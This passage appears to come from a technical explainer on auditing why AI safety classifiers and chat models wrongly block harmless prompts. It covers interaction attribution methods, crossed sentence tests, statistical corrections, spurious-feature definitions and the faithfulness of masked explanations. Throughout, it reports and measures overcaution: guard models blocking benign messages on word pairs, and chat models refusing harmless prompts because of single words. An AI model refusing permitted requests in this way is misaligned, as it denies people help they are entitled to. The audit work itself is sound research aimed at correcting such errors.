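The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of calls to the classifier. Butler and colleagues gave ProxySPEX between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks, a rule of thumb from related problems in signal processing that comes with no guarantee here. They estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 calls for 100 terms. Kang and colleagues list 31,488 calls for their main setting, which uses 256 masks per grouping, and 7,872 for a smaller one that uses 64.

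We need a guard model's speed to convert the number of calls into running time. In another experiment, Butler and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 120 exam questions in about 1.7 seconds, or about 14 milliseconds per question, using one H100 graphics processor and batches of 50. A guard model of the same size might be about as fast, since it needs to produce only one token.

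| Method | Calls for 100 terms | Calls for 300 terms | Estimated time for 300 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 10,102 | 90,302 | 21 minutes |
| SPEX, main setting | 31,488 | 35,328 | 8 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, 8 × *n* log₂ *n* | 5,315 | 19,749 | 5 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, 2 × *n* log₂ *n* | 1,329 | 4,937 | 1 minute |

The times don't include training the trees, which can take several minutes if the auditor tries many settings. ProxySHAP works with any number of masks, so it can use the same number of calls as ProxySPEX.

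An operator with its own hardware could run any of these methods on a single prompt. At 100 terms, even checking every pair with Archipelago takes fewer calls than SPEX. The number of calls matters more in an audit of 1,000 blocked prompts of 300 words each, where ProxySPEX at its smallest budget would take about 19 hours and Archipelago about 15 days. It also matters to an outsider who depends on a vendor's service. At a hypothetical limit of 60 requests a minute, 4,937 calls take 82 minutes and 35,328 take almost ten hours.

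### When the vendor returns only a verdict

All three methods require a score, but many users see only whether the system blocked the prompt, as with ChatGPT's router in 2025. An auditor can still run the same calculations by coding a block as 1 and no block as 0, but loses three things.

Verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether a conjunction is in the score or only in the decision. The conjunctive and additive classifiers from the birthday example give the same verdicts at a threshold of 0.6, so no number of calls that return only verdicts will tell them apart.

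The auditor also learns much less from each call. Suppose the classifier blocks a prompt only if it contains at least nine of ten particular words. Random masks that remove half of the prompt would leave at least nine of them only about 1% of the time, so 4,937 masks would produce about 53 blocks. Masks that keep 90% of the words would trigger a block about 74% of the time. Boosted trees can learn from these lighter masks too, but the auditor should then test them on similar masks, and the *R*² will apply only to prompts that are lightly masked.

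Sparsity may also disappear. A score that adds up many small contributions has no interactions, but applying a threshold turns it into a decision with many. ProxySPEX could then return a long list of interactions that exist only because of the threshold.

Repeated calls help only if the verdict is partly random, as when a guard model samples its answer instead of applying a fixed threshold. The share of "unsafe" answers then estimates the score. If the true probability of an "unsafe" answer is 0.5, a standard error of 0.1 requires 25 calls per mask. This would raise the smallest ProxySPEX budget for 300 words from 4,937 calls to more than 123,000.

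### Grouping words into phrases or sentences

Larger terms greatly reduce the computation the search needs. A 300-word prompt with 15 sentences has only 105 pairs of sentences, and ProxySPEX would need between 117 and 469 masks. Masking whole sentences also leaves the remaining text grammatical, so the scores better reflect how the classifier treats real prompts. Kang and colleagues used sentences as terms for HotpotQA to find the facts behind an answer. In one input of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

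Sentences are too coarse a unit for finding a rule about words. In "My girlfriend is upset that I forgot her birthday", "girlfriend" and "upset" are in the same sentence, so their interaction becomes part of that sentence's own effect and doesn't appear as an interaction. If the two words are in different sentences of 20 words each, the sentences do interact, but any of 400 pairs of words could be responsible. Phrases are a compromise, although a phrase such as "girlfriend is upset" still hides the interaction between the two words.

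An auditor can reduce the loss by searching in two stages, first over sentences and then over the words in the two sentences that matter most, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If those two sentences contain 40 words, the second stage takes between 426 and 1,703 masks. Even the larger budgets for both stages add up to less than half of the smallest ProxySPEX budget for 300 separate words. The auditor should also split any sentence that has a large effect by itself, because it may contain the whole rule. The two-stage search can still fail when the prompt repeats the pattern elsewhere. If another sentence contains "my brother is furious", the classifier may keep blocking the prompt whatever the auditor masks in the first one.

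## From one blocked prompt to a general rule

An interaction between "girlfriend" and "upset" in one blocked prompt only suggests how the classifier might treat other prompts. The classifier might react to any relationship word near any negative emotion, to "girlfriend" but not "husband", or to something peculiar to this sentence. To find out, an auditor has to pool interactions from many prompts, state the pattern as a rule, and test the rule on sentences not used to find it.

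### From pairs of words to pairs of classes

The auditor first collects false positives and checks each one against the policy, because existing labels are not always reliable. *GLiGuard* (2026), which tests a guard model on five benchmarks, reports that many of the model's apparent false positives were prompts its developers thought it was right to flag, such as questions about covert poisoning. Developers have an interest in seeing their model's errors that way, but a prompt that the policy forbids would still mislead an audit if it were counted as a false positive.

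The sample also needs harmless prompts that the classifier allowed. False positives are harmless prompts that scored high, so a sample of only false positives contains too many prompts in which the suspected interaction was strong. It also leaves out every message like "My wife is sad that the series ended" that the classifier allowed.

The auditor then computes interactions for all the prompts with the same method and on the same scale, preferably log-odds. Individual word pairs will seldom recur often enough to average. Thirty relationship words and a hundred emotion words make 3,000 pairs, most of which won't appear even once in a few hundred prompts. The auditor therefore sorts words into classes, such as relationship words ("girlfriend", "husband", "ex") and negative emotions ("upset", "furious", "lonely"). The auditor should write these lists before looking at any interactions, to avoid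 the temptation to drop words that don't fit. Somebody also has to check the words in context, since a "partner" may be a business partner.

Once the classes are fixed, the auditor can mask all the words in a class together as a single term, as with "upset" and "furious" earlier. Each prompt then gives one number per pair of classes, so a long message full of emotion words counts no more than a short one. A prompt containing words from 20 classes needs 211 scores: one for the full prompt, 20 with one class masked and 190 with two masked.

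The averages might look like this, in log-odds and with invented numbers:

| | Negative emotion | Positive emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship word | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Other person ("dentist", "neighbour") | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Positive emotions and other people are the control classes. If the classifier reacted to anybody being upset, the interaction between other people and negative emotions (0.5) would be close to 2.1. If it reacted to relationship words near any emotion, the interaction between relationship words and positive emotions (0.3) would also be close to 2.1. The part specific to relationship words and negative emotions is (2.1 − 0.3) − (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.5. The control words should fill the same grammatical roles as the words they are compared with, because masking the subject of a sentence damages the sentence more than masking an adverb does.

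A high average can come from one word, so the auditor should recompute it with each word left out in turn. If the average drops from 2.1 to 0.4 without "husband", the classifier's problem is specific to that word, and the rule about relationship words is wrong.

### Correcting for the number of pairs tried

Twenty classes form 190 pairs. Even if no classes interacted, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about nine or ten significant results by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a pair would need a p-value below 0.00026. This is manageable for classes, but a vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs, and correcting for that many tests would hide all but the most extreme effects.

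A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported pairs that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/190, and keeps every pair up to that point. Its guarantee can fail under some kinds of dependence between tests, and tests of pairs that share a term are dependent. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version holds under any dependence, but with 190 pairs its limits are about 5.8 times stricter.

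No correction helps if the p-values are wrong. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, simulated ten datasets with 30 features, only ten of which affected the outcome. They computed p-values for interactions by random permutation and then applied each of the two procedures. Neither kept the false discovery rate at the target of 20%. They also point out that many interaction scores are high for any two features that are individually important. Their method, Diamond, adds dummy features that imitate the statistical relationships among the real ones but don't affect the outcome. It then uses the pairs involving dummies to estimate how many findings are false. Control classes serve a similar purpose in an audit, but without Diamond's guarantee. Diamond requires training a model on the real and dummy features together,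 so it can't be applied to a classifier already in use.

A finding can also be checked by replication. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) train two models on separate halves of the training data and test whether an interaction in one reappears in the other. In French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction in one model was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the other model reproduced 78% of the pattern. Although the interaction between age and region ranked fifth, the other model reproduced only 3% of it. Gao and Sun also prove that replication alone is not enough, because two models can show nearly the same effect even when it is too weak to matter. Their method, LENS, therefore also requires a minimum strength. On ten standard synthetic tests, it found 91% of the interactions that mattered and no false ones, while Diamond found 45%.

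LENS, however, has a different purpose from an audit. A researcher studying insurance claims can treat a quirk found in only one of two trained models as noise, but an auditor wants to find that quirk if the model is the one blocking people's messages. The auditor can adapt the method by splitting the prompts instead of the training data, looking for pairs of classes in one half and keeping only those that reappear in the other half at a strength fixed in advance.

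### Methods that output rules directly

#### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, skip the interaction scores and search for a rule straight away. An anchor is a set of words from the prompt that is enough to keep the classifier's decision the same, whatever happens to the rest of the text. More exactly, a set *A* is an anchor for a prompt *x* if

precision(*A*) = the probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), for random variations *z* of the prompt that keep every word in *A*

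is at least some target, usually 0.95. Here *f* is the decision to block or allow. For a network that rated "This movie is not bad" positive, the anchor was "not" and "bad".

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. At each step it keeps the ten or so most precise candidates, using most of its calls on those that are hard to tell apart. Among the rules that reach the target, it returns the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of random variations the rule applies to. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules it has already found.

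For the conjunctive classifier in the birthday example, suppose that each word outside the anchor is masked half the time. Keeping only "girlfriend" gives a precision of 0.5, because "upset" survives in half of the variations. Keeping both words gives a precision of 1, so the anchor is the pair. The additive classifier from the same example has the same anchor, because it also blocks only when both words are present. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) show more generally that, for a classifier that adds up word weights, a simplified version of Anchors collects the words with the largest weights until it reaches the target precision. We can therefore conclude from a two-word anchor that the two words are enough for a block, but not that they interact in the score.

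Anchors can also omit one of two words that a classifier requires together. Lopardo and Garreau's group tested a classifier that returned "positive" whenever a review contained both "very" and "good". With four copies of "very" in the review, the anchor usually contained both words. With five, "very" disappeared. If "good" is kept and each "very" is masked half the time, at least one of the five remains with a probability of 1 − 1/32, or 0.97, so "good" alone passes the 0.95 target. The same would happen in a long message with one "girlfriend" and five different words for being unhappy. The anchor would be "girlfriend", and an auditor might wrongly conclude that this word alone triggers the classifier.

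Anchors help people predict what a model will do. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 26 students, who all knew some machine learning, one explanation and asked them to predict a model's answers to new questions about a picture. Those who saw an anchor got 93% of the predictions they chose to make right, compared with 57.5% for LIME. Participants made fewer predictions with anchors, because an anchor makes it clear when it doesn't apply.

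An auditor can also summarize the classifier by computing an anchor for every blocked prompt and picking the few that together cover the most prompts. In one test by Ribeiro and colleagues, which involved predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, an average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, while ten well-chosen ones covered about half. Text would need word classes here too, because otherwise "girlfriend" with "upset" and "husband" with "furious" count as separate rules. Ribeiro and colleagues' method can handle this if "contains a relationship word" is among the available conditions.

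Anchors are less informative for prompts that barely pass the threshold. In an income dataset, one person's predicted chance of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, and the anchor needed nine of the person's twelve attributes. A reader could learn little from it except that the case was close.

#### Searching the training data

An operator who has the training data can look for the rule there. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, learn a grammar from the examples without using their labels. The grammar assigns each sentence a tree, and each symbol in the tree comes to represent a type of word or phrase. The researchers then list the phrases that appear in the trees, calculate how informative the presence of each one is about the label, and group the most informative phrases by symbol.

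The grouping provides word classes without hand-written lists. In film reviews, one symbol produced "4/10", "my grade: f" and "1/2 from ****", all of which reveal the rating. In a dataset of sentences labelled subjective or objective, one symbol produced "his wife", "his father" and "his mother". These and similar phrases occurred in 1,628 training sentences, 80.1% of them objective, because the objective sentences came from plot summaries and the subjective ones from reviews. A safety dataset that took its crisis messages from a relationship forum and its harmless ones from homework questions would have the same flaw.

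A classifier may not use a pattern that exists in its data, so Friedman and colleagues tested that separately. One of their patterns, similar to the running example, comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where a pair containing opposites such as "black" and "white" is usually labelled a contradiction. They added an opposite adjective to an unrelated noun, so that one sentence mentioned black dogs and the other a white ball. In 71.1% of 281 cases that a BERT classifier had originally labelled correctly, at least one such edit changed its answer to "contradiction". Neither adjective indicated a contradiction by itself. The classifier had learned to associate the pair with contradiction without learning to account for what each adjective described.

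Like sampling and occlusion, the method lists only phrases of consecutive words, so it would miss a pair of words that are far apart. The version for sentence pairs also needs so much computation that the product of the two sentence lengths had to stay below 225. An operator who already suspects a pair of classes can check it without a grammar by counting the training examples that contain both classes and how many of those are labeled "distress".

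### A crossed test with natural sentences

Every method so far has either worked with damaged text or looked at the data instead of the classifier. The deciding test uses ordinary sentences that cross the two factors, so that each sentence appears with and without a relationship word, and with and without a negative emotion:

- My dentist is aware that I was late.
- My girlfriend is aware that I was late.
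- My dentist is upset that I was late.
- My girlfriend is upset that I was late.

All four are grammatical and harmless, and they differ only in the two factors. The auditor writes many such sentence frames and fills each with several words from each class, including words that did not appear in the original false positives. People should read the resulting sentences, since a substitution can make an ordinary sentence strange or worrying.

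Suppose the auditor tests 500 prompts of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Blocked | Block rate | Odds of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Relationship word | 10 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Negative emotion | 20 | 4% | 0.042 |
| Both | 190 | 38% | 0.613 |

If the effects of the two factors were additive, the classifier would block 2 + 4 − 1 = 5% of the prompts with both. It blocks 38%, an excess of 33 percentage points. The standard error of that excess is about 2.5 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

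In log-odds, the interaction is

ln(190/310) − ln(10/490) − ln(20/480) + ln(5/495) ≈ 1.99

Its standard error is the square root of the sum of one over each count, blocked and allowed:

√(1/190 + 1/310 + 1/10 + 1/490 + 1/20 + 1/480 + 1/5 + 1/495) ≈ 0.60

The interaction is about 3.3 standard errors from zero, and its exponential is a ratio of about 7. A negative emotion multiplies the odds of a block by about 4 when there is no relationship word and by about 30, roughly 7 times as much, when there is one. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 2.2 to 24, so the test shows that the interaction exists, but its size is uncertain.

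Over half of the uncertainty comes from the "neither" row, where the classifier blocked only five prompts. If it had blocked two, the interaction would have been 1.06. Testing 5,000 prompts with neither factor would lower the standard error to 0.43 if the classifier still blocked 1% of them. Such prompts are easy to write.

The log-odds version also helps check whether the threshold alone explains the conjunction. Suppose a classifier adds a fixed amount to its score for each factor, the rest of the sentence moves the score up or down at random, and the classifier blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. If the random part follows a logistic distribution, the factors' effects on the log-odds of blocking add up exactly, and the classifier would block 7.8% of the prompts with both factors. That is more than the 5% expected from adding percentages, but still far below 38%. Real sentences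 may not vary in this way, so an operator who can see the scores should also compare the average scores in the four rows.

The calculation assumes 500 independent prompts per row. Prompts made from the same frame are not independent, because a frame that mentions a hospital, for example, may raise the score of every prompt made from it. If the 500 prompts come from 50 frames, the true uncertainty could be noticeably larger than the calculation suggests. The usual remedy is to draw 50 frames at random with replacement from the original 50, recompute the interaction, repeat this at least a thousand times, and measure how much the interaction varies.

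### A crossed design applied to chat models

No published study seems to have run this test on relationship words and negative emotions. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran a related crossed experiment on refusals by chat models, which can refuse prompts without a separate classifier. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harmful-sounding word and a neutral one of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden", and they added one or the other to the end of the prompt.

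For every prompt *p* and word pair *w*, they recorded the difference between the model's internal state with the harmful-sounding word and with the neutral one, just before the model began its answer. They split this difference into four parts:

*D*(*p*, *w*) = shared part + prompt part(*p*) + word part(*w*) + interaction(*p*, *w*)

The shared part is the average over all the combinations. The prompt part is how far a particular prompt departs from that average, whichever word follows it, and the word part is the same for a particular word. The interaction is whatever remains. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, the shares were:

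| Part | Share of the squared difference |
|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts and words | 0.30 |
| Prompt | 0.32 |
| Word | 0.15 |
| Prompt and word together | 0.23 |

So 23% of the effect depended on the particular combination of word and prompt, which no list of dangerous words could capture. At the next token, the interaction was larger (0.30) and the shared part smaller (0.21). These figures are shares of a change inside the model, not of refusals. But after the researchers removed everything that the prompt alone or the word alone could explain, the remaining internal change along the shared direction still had a correlation of 0.65 with the remaining change in refusals, on prompts and words they had held back.

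Results on benign prompts support the same conclusion. The researchers used the shared direction to rank more than 71,000 words by how strongly each pushed the model towards refusing. They based one ranking on harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B already tended to refuse and another on harmless prompts that it almost never refused. The two rankings correlated only weakly (0.32). "Bomb" ranked above 97% of words in one and above 70% in the other. When Zhang and colleagues appended the ten highest-ranked words from the second list to 20 new prompts of the kind the model almost always answered, refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

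This result supports the idea that a word's effect depends on its surroundings, but it is not evidence for the rule in the running example, because the interaction is between a word and a whole prompt. The highest-ranked words were also mostly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes, which are alarming by themselves. An auditor can still copy the design, which tests on words and prompts that were both held back. That is a much harder check than testing the same few words in new sentences.

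### When a confirmed rule is spurious

If the crossed test confirms the rule, the operator might reply that the rule is reasonable because the training data contain many reports of abuse by a partner, so the pair does make the label "distress" more likely. Whether that makes the rule legitimate depends on what "spurious" means, and researchers disagree about this.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label, and any correlation between the two is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews, because a competent reader knows that the word can be negated or used sarcastically. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews because of how people write them, and using that correlation is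 not evidence that a model understands the reviews.

They also show how easily such correlations arise. Suppose all possible examples containing some word are split evenly between two labels, but the people collecting the data discard a fraction *r* of those with one label. The other label's share becomes 1/(2 − *r*). Discarding half of those examples raises that share from 50% to 67%, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't change it. However, more data makes small imbalances easier to detect. A share of 52% is unremarkable in 100 examples but four standard errors from an even split in 10,000. Almost every word in a large dataset will therefore fail the test, including many that hardly affect the classifier.

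Gardner and colleagues' argument is about single words, and they say that meaning lies in combinations. Taken literally, it doesn't rule out a classifier that relies on "girlfriend" together with "upset". In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply that combinations can mislead in the same way. Their example is a tiny training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model could still memorise "very good" as positive and then get "not very good" wrong.

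Balancing the pairs as well would go too far. The pairs are all a classifier can learn from in this training set, so making each one equally common in positive and negative examples would leave it nothing to learn. Treating every informative pair as spurious would also mean rejecting sound conjunctive rules, such as the one about a home address and a threat.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes whether a feature predicts the label in the data from whether changing the feature would change the correct label. The strict definition treats these as one question. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza was amazing" leaves the review just as positive. This kind of correlation is worth removing. But if reviewers use negation half the time whatever their opinion, neither "wasn't"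 nor "delicious" predicts the label alone, though changing either one reverses the meaning of "The pizza wasn't delicious". No statistic computed from the data distinguishes these cases, and Eisenstein concludes that doing so requires knowledge of the task.

Eisenstein's question is better for an audit because a safety policy defines what should change the label. Replacing "husband" with "dentist" in "My husband is furious that I burned the lasagne" makes the sentence odd but no less dangerous, so the label under the policy stays the same, and the classifier's label should too. The operator's reply about abuse reports is true but insufficient. It shows that the pair predicts the label in the training data, as "pizza" does, but not whether the pair matters to the policy in this message.

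The pair in the running example does matter in some messages. "My husband is furious and he is waiting outside" is worrying in a way that "My husband is tired and he is waiting outside" is not. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) call a feature necessary to the extent that changing it would change the correct label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it to an example would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is neither, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary and never sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence. The pair is like "not" in this respect. A classifier may reasonably raise its score when the pair appears, but it should not block a message on the pair alone.

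### Testing the pair in harmful and harmless prompts

Since the pair is sometimes necessary, it would be a mistake to demand that the score never change when the pair is removed. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes such invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that ought to reverse the label. An audit of this rule needs both. The auditor keeps the pair and changes whether anyone is in danger:

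- My husband is furious that I burned the lasagne.
- My husband is furious and has locked me in the bedroom.

The auditor also writes versions of both without the pair, such as "The neighbours know that I burned the lasagne" and "A man has locked me in his flat". "Danger" here stands for whatever the policy wants the classifier to catch. People who know the policy should label the prompts without seeing the scores, and prompts they cannot agree on should go into a separate group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier blocks these shares:

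| | With the pair | Without the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 92% | 55% |
| No danger | 38% | 1% |

The 38% confirms that the pair often triggers a block when nobody is in danger, which makes the rule spurious under this policy. The 92% shows that the classifier has learned something besides the pair, because it distinguishes the two kinds of message that contain it. If both figures had been around 90%, the pair would have explained nearly all the blocks on these messages. The 55% is a different and possibly more serious problem, because a classifier that relies on relationship words misses many people whose danger comes from somebody else. An audit that looked only at false positives would not detect this.

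If the classifier instead blocked 92% of the dangerous messages with the pair and 2% of the harmless ones, the pair would be raising the score without deciding the outcome, even if the crossed test had found a statistically significant interaction. The operator has to decide what rate of unnecessary blocks between 2% and 38% is acceptable.

The result also depends on how the auditor writes the prompts. Joshi and colleagues tested whether classifiers predict that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of a purpose-built set of counterexamples and 93.6% of counterexamples picked from an ordinary dataset. The purpose-built set contained passive sentences and other constructions that were rare in the training data, so some of the errors on it were not caused by shared words.

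The bedroom example has the same weakness, because it adds the word "locked". A classifier that blocks every message containing "locked" would pass the test without distinguishing dangerous situations from harmless ones. The auditor should therefore describe danger in many ways, put words like "locked" into harmless prompts ("My husband is furious that I locked us out"), and include real messages where privacy allows.

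## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An interaction computed from masked prompts can mislead an auditor in several ways. The surrogate may predict the masked scores badly, which the *R*² tests of SPEX and its successors would detect. It may predict them well even though the classifier treats masked text differently from the prompts people write. An explanation can also seem convincing because it names the words a reader expected, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers call this plausibility, which is easier to measure than faithfulness, and studies sometimes report one as if it were the other.

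### Masked text as unfamiliar input

Safety classifiers learn from whole messages. If an auditor masks half of the birthday prompt, the classifier may have to score "girlfriend is that her". Such input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data. The classifier still returns a score, even though nothing in its training established what that score should be.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. Someone trains BERT to rate single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary, and then explains each rating by replacing the word with BERT's mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word. The importance of "awful" is its rating minus the rating of the mask token. But the dictionary has no entry for that token, so its rating depends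 on the state of the network before this training. A different starting state could change the importance of every word without changing the rating of any. Part of the explanation therefore doesn't describe what the model learned from its data, although readers assume it does. BERT saw mask tokens in its earlier, general training, but Hase and colleagues count only the final training on the task.

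### How fillers change an interaction

A filler's effect on the classifier's output only sometimes cancels out of the interaction. The table gives invented log-odds for the birthday prompt under three kinds of masking.

| Words kept | Neutral words | Deletion | Mask token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "girlfriend" | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| "upset" | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
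| Interaction | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The auditor's neutral replacements are "dentist" for "girlfriend" and "aware" for "upset", so every version is an ordinary sentence. Deletion leaves gaps, and each gap adds 0.5 to the classifier's score. Mask tokens add a single 2.0, however many are present, because the classifier treats the strange symbol as it would an attempt to disguise a request.

Deleting words gives the same interaction as replacing them with neutral words because the side effects of deletion add up. The interaction formula subtracts 0.5 for each of the two versions with one gap and adds 1.0 for the version with two gaps, so they cancel. The mask token's side effect is the same whether it appears once or twice, so the formula subtracts 2.0 twice and adds it only once, which makes the interaction 2.0 too small. The interaction can also come out too large. If one gap had no side effect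 but two gaps raised the classifier's score, any two words would show a positive interaction, even if the classifier only added up their separate effects.

Errors like these affect every pair of words in the prompt, so an auditor can look for them by computing interactions between words that should not matter, such as "that" and "forgot". If those interactions are also about −2.0, the filler is probably the cause.

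Replacing masked words with other words keeps the text more natural, but the replacements can trigger the same rule as the original word. A language model asked to fill the gap in "My … is upset that I forgot her birthday" will often choose "wife" or "mother". If the classifier reacts to every relationship word, masking "girlfriend" this way hardly lowers the score, and the measured interaction shrinks or disappears. Choosing replacements at random avoids this but produces sentences such as "My although is upset". An auditor who already suspects a rule can choose neutral words by hand, as in the crossed test, but a search over thousands of masks requires an automatic method.

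### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the filler matters in practice. They tested seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. For each text they ranked the tokens in two ways, by attention (the weight the network gives each token when it combines information) and by gradient. They kept the top 20% of tokens, removed or replaced the rest, and calculated how much of the prediction remained:

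share retained = (score with only the top tokens − score of an empty input) / (full score − score of an empty input)

They then repeated this for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, and a ranking no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

In their worked example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input a score of 0.50. The explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, these two score 0.72, which retains 79% of the review's gain over the empty input and beats 92% of the random sets. With the other words replaced by tokens from other reviews, the score is 0.61, which retains 39% of the gain and beats 68% of the random sets.

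Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and ranking method had a win rate below 50%. Most of the 18 used gradients, which tended to rank function words at the start of a sentence highest. Most of the 18 also had win rates above 40%, so they were closer to uninformative than systematically wrong. These failures would have been missed without the random sets, because removing most of a text changes the score regardless of the explanation.

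Changing the filler sometimes reversed the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on pairs of sentences, the attention ranking had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, it was about 77% with both. In 5 of the 28 attention settings, changing the filler moved the win rate across 55%, the level Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. On long film reviews, most models had higher win rates under replacement, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little recognisable text. Mask-like symbols gave the lowest win rates. In a small test on GPT-2, the attention ranking's win rate fell from 59.8% under deletion to 12.9% when a symbol for unknown words replaced the missing ones.

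These experiments tested rankings of single words, so they don't show how often interactions are wrong. But a pair's interaction depends on at least three masked versions of the prompt, and a bad filler can distort each one. Basu and Chakraborty's proposed remedy applies to interactions with little change. An auditor can compute a suspected interaction with two fillers and compare it with the interactions of randomly chosen pairs from the same prompt. Agreement between the fillers is good evidence for the interaction, though both could share an error.

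### Training the model on masked inputs

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness more strictly, in a way that would rule out most masking of existing models. The first condition, agreement, is that the explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the score changes when someone alters the input. The second, validity, is that the developers must have trained the model on inputs altered in that way, or adjusted its training to handle them. Under this definition, replacing words with zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks mainly shows how a model extrapolates to text it was never prepared for.

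Steerling-8B, built by Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, meets the validity condition for masked tokens because it learned language by restoring randomly hidden tokens. The researchers therefore have an interest in a definition that favours such models, but their argument still applies to Llama Guard and similar classifiers. Unless the developers of those classifiers used masked prompts in training, no interaction computed from masks would count as faithful, however high its *R*².

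An operator could meet the condition by training its guard model further on randomly masked prompts. The explanations would then describe the retrained model. That is fine if the operator also deploys it, but they would not explain why the old classifier blocked a message last week. Hase and colleagues make the more general point that a model trained to handle masked inputs is a different model from the original.

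Validity also doesn't guarantee that a model will treat a mask as the absence of information. A model that has learned to restore missing words may infer that a masked word before "is upset that I forgot her birthday" probably refers to a partner or relative. Its score could then stay high for the same reason as when a language model fills the gap with "wife". For existing classifiers, ordinary sentences with hand-picked substitutes come closer to satisfying the condition, since those classifiers learned from whole sentences.

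### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to test an interaction method is to apply it to a model whose rule the researcher knows. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small neural networks to tell correct strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones in artificial languages. They used only networks that reached 100% accuracy, so each had very likely learned the rule of its language.

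In one language, the first two symbols of a string must be identical and the rest are irrelevant, so the only true interaction is between those two. The other language consists of properly nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket should interact with the one that closes it. The researchers scored each method by how highly it ranked the true pairs. A score of 1 means the method always ranked the true pairs first, and random rankings score about 0.5.

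| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: correct strings | Identical symbols: corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

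The column headings name the filler. "Zeros" is an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no symbol in the language. For "correct strings" and "corrupted strings", the researchers took the fillers from other examples and averaged the results. The most successful filler for the brackets replaced every round bracket with a square one and vice versa, which keeps the string's structure but none of its symbols.

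Real strings work as filler for the identical-symbol rule because the rule still applies after symbols are replaced. If a string starts with "aa" and a correct filler string starts with "bb", the network accepts "aa" and "bb" but rejects "ab" and "ba", so the interaction between the first two symbols is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. If the filler string is corrupted and starts with "bc", the network accepts only "aa", and the interaction is 1. Later symbols don't affect the answer, so their interactions are 0. With zeros as filler, the network receives inputs that are neither "a", "b" nor "c", and the rule no longer determines its answer.

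The two Shapley-based indices therefore recovered both rules, but only with suitable fillers. They did almost as well on the brackets (0.99) when the researchers drew the missing symbols from strings that matched the remaining symbols. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail. Neither method was reliable, but this conclusion is too strong for the identical-symbol rule, where each was perfect with one filler. Archipelago may have been at a disadvantage because it merges pairs into groups, while the test ranks pairs. A plain Hessian, which needs no filler, scored 0.93 on the identical symbols and 0.41 on the brackets.

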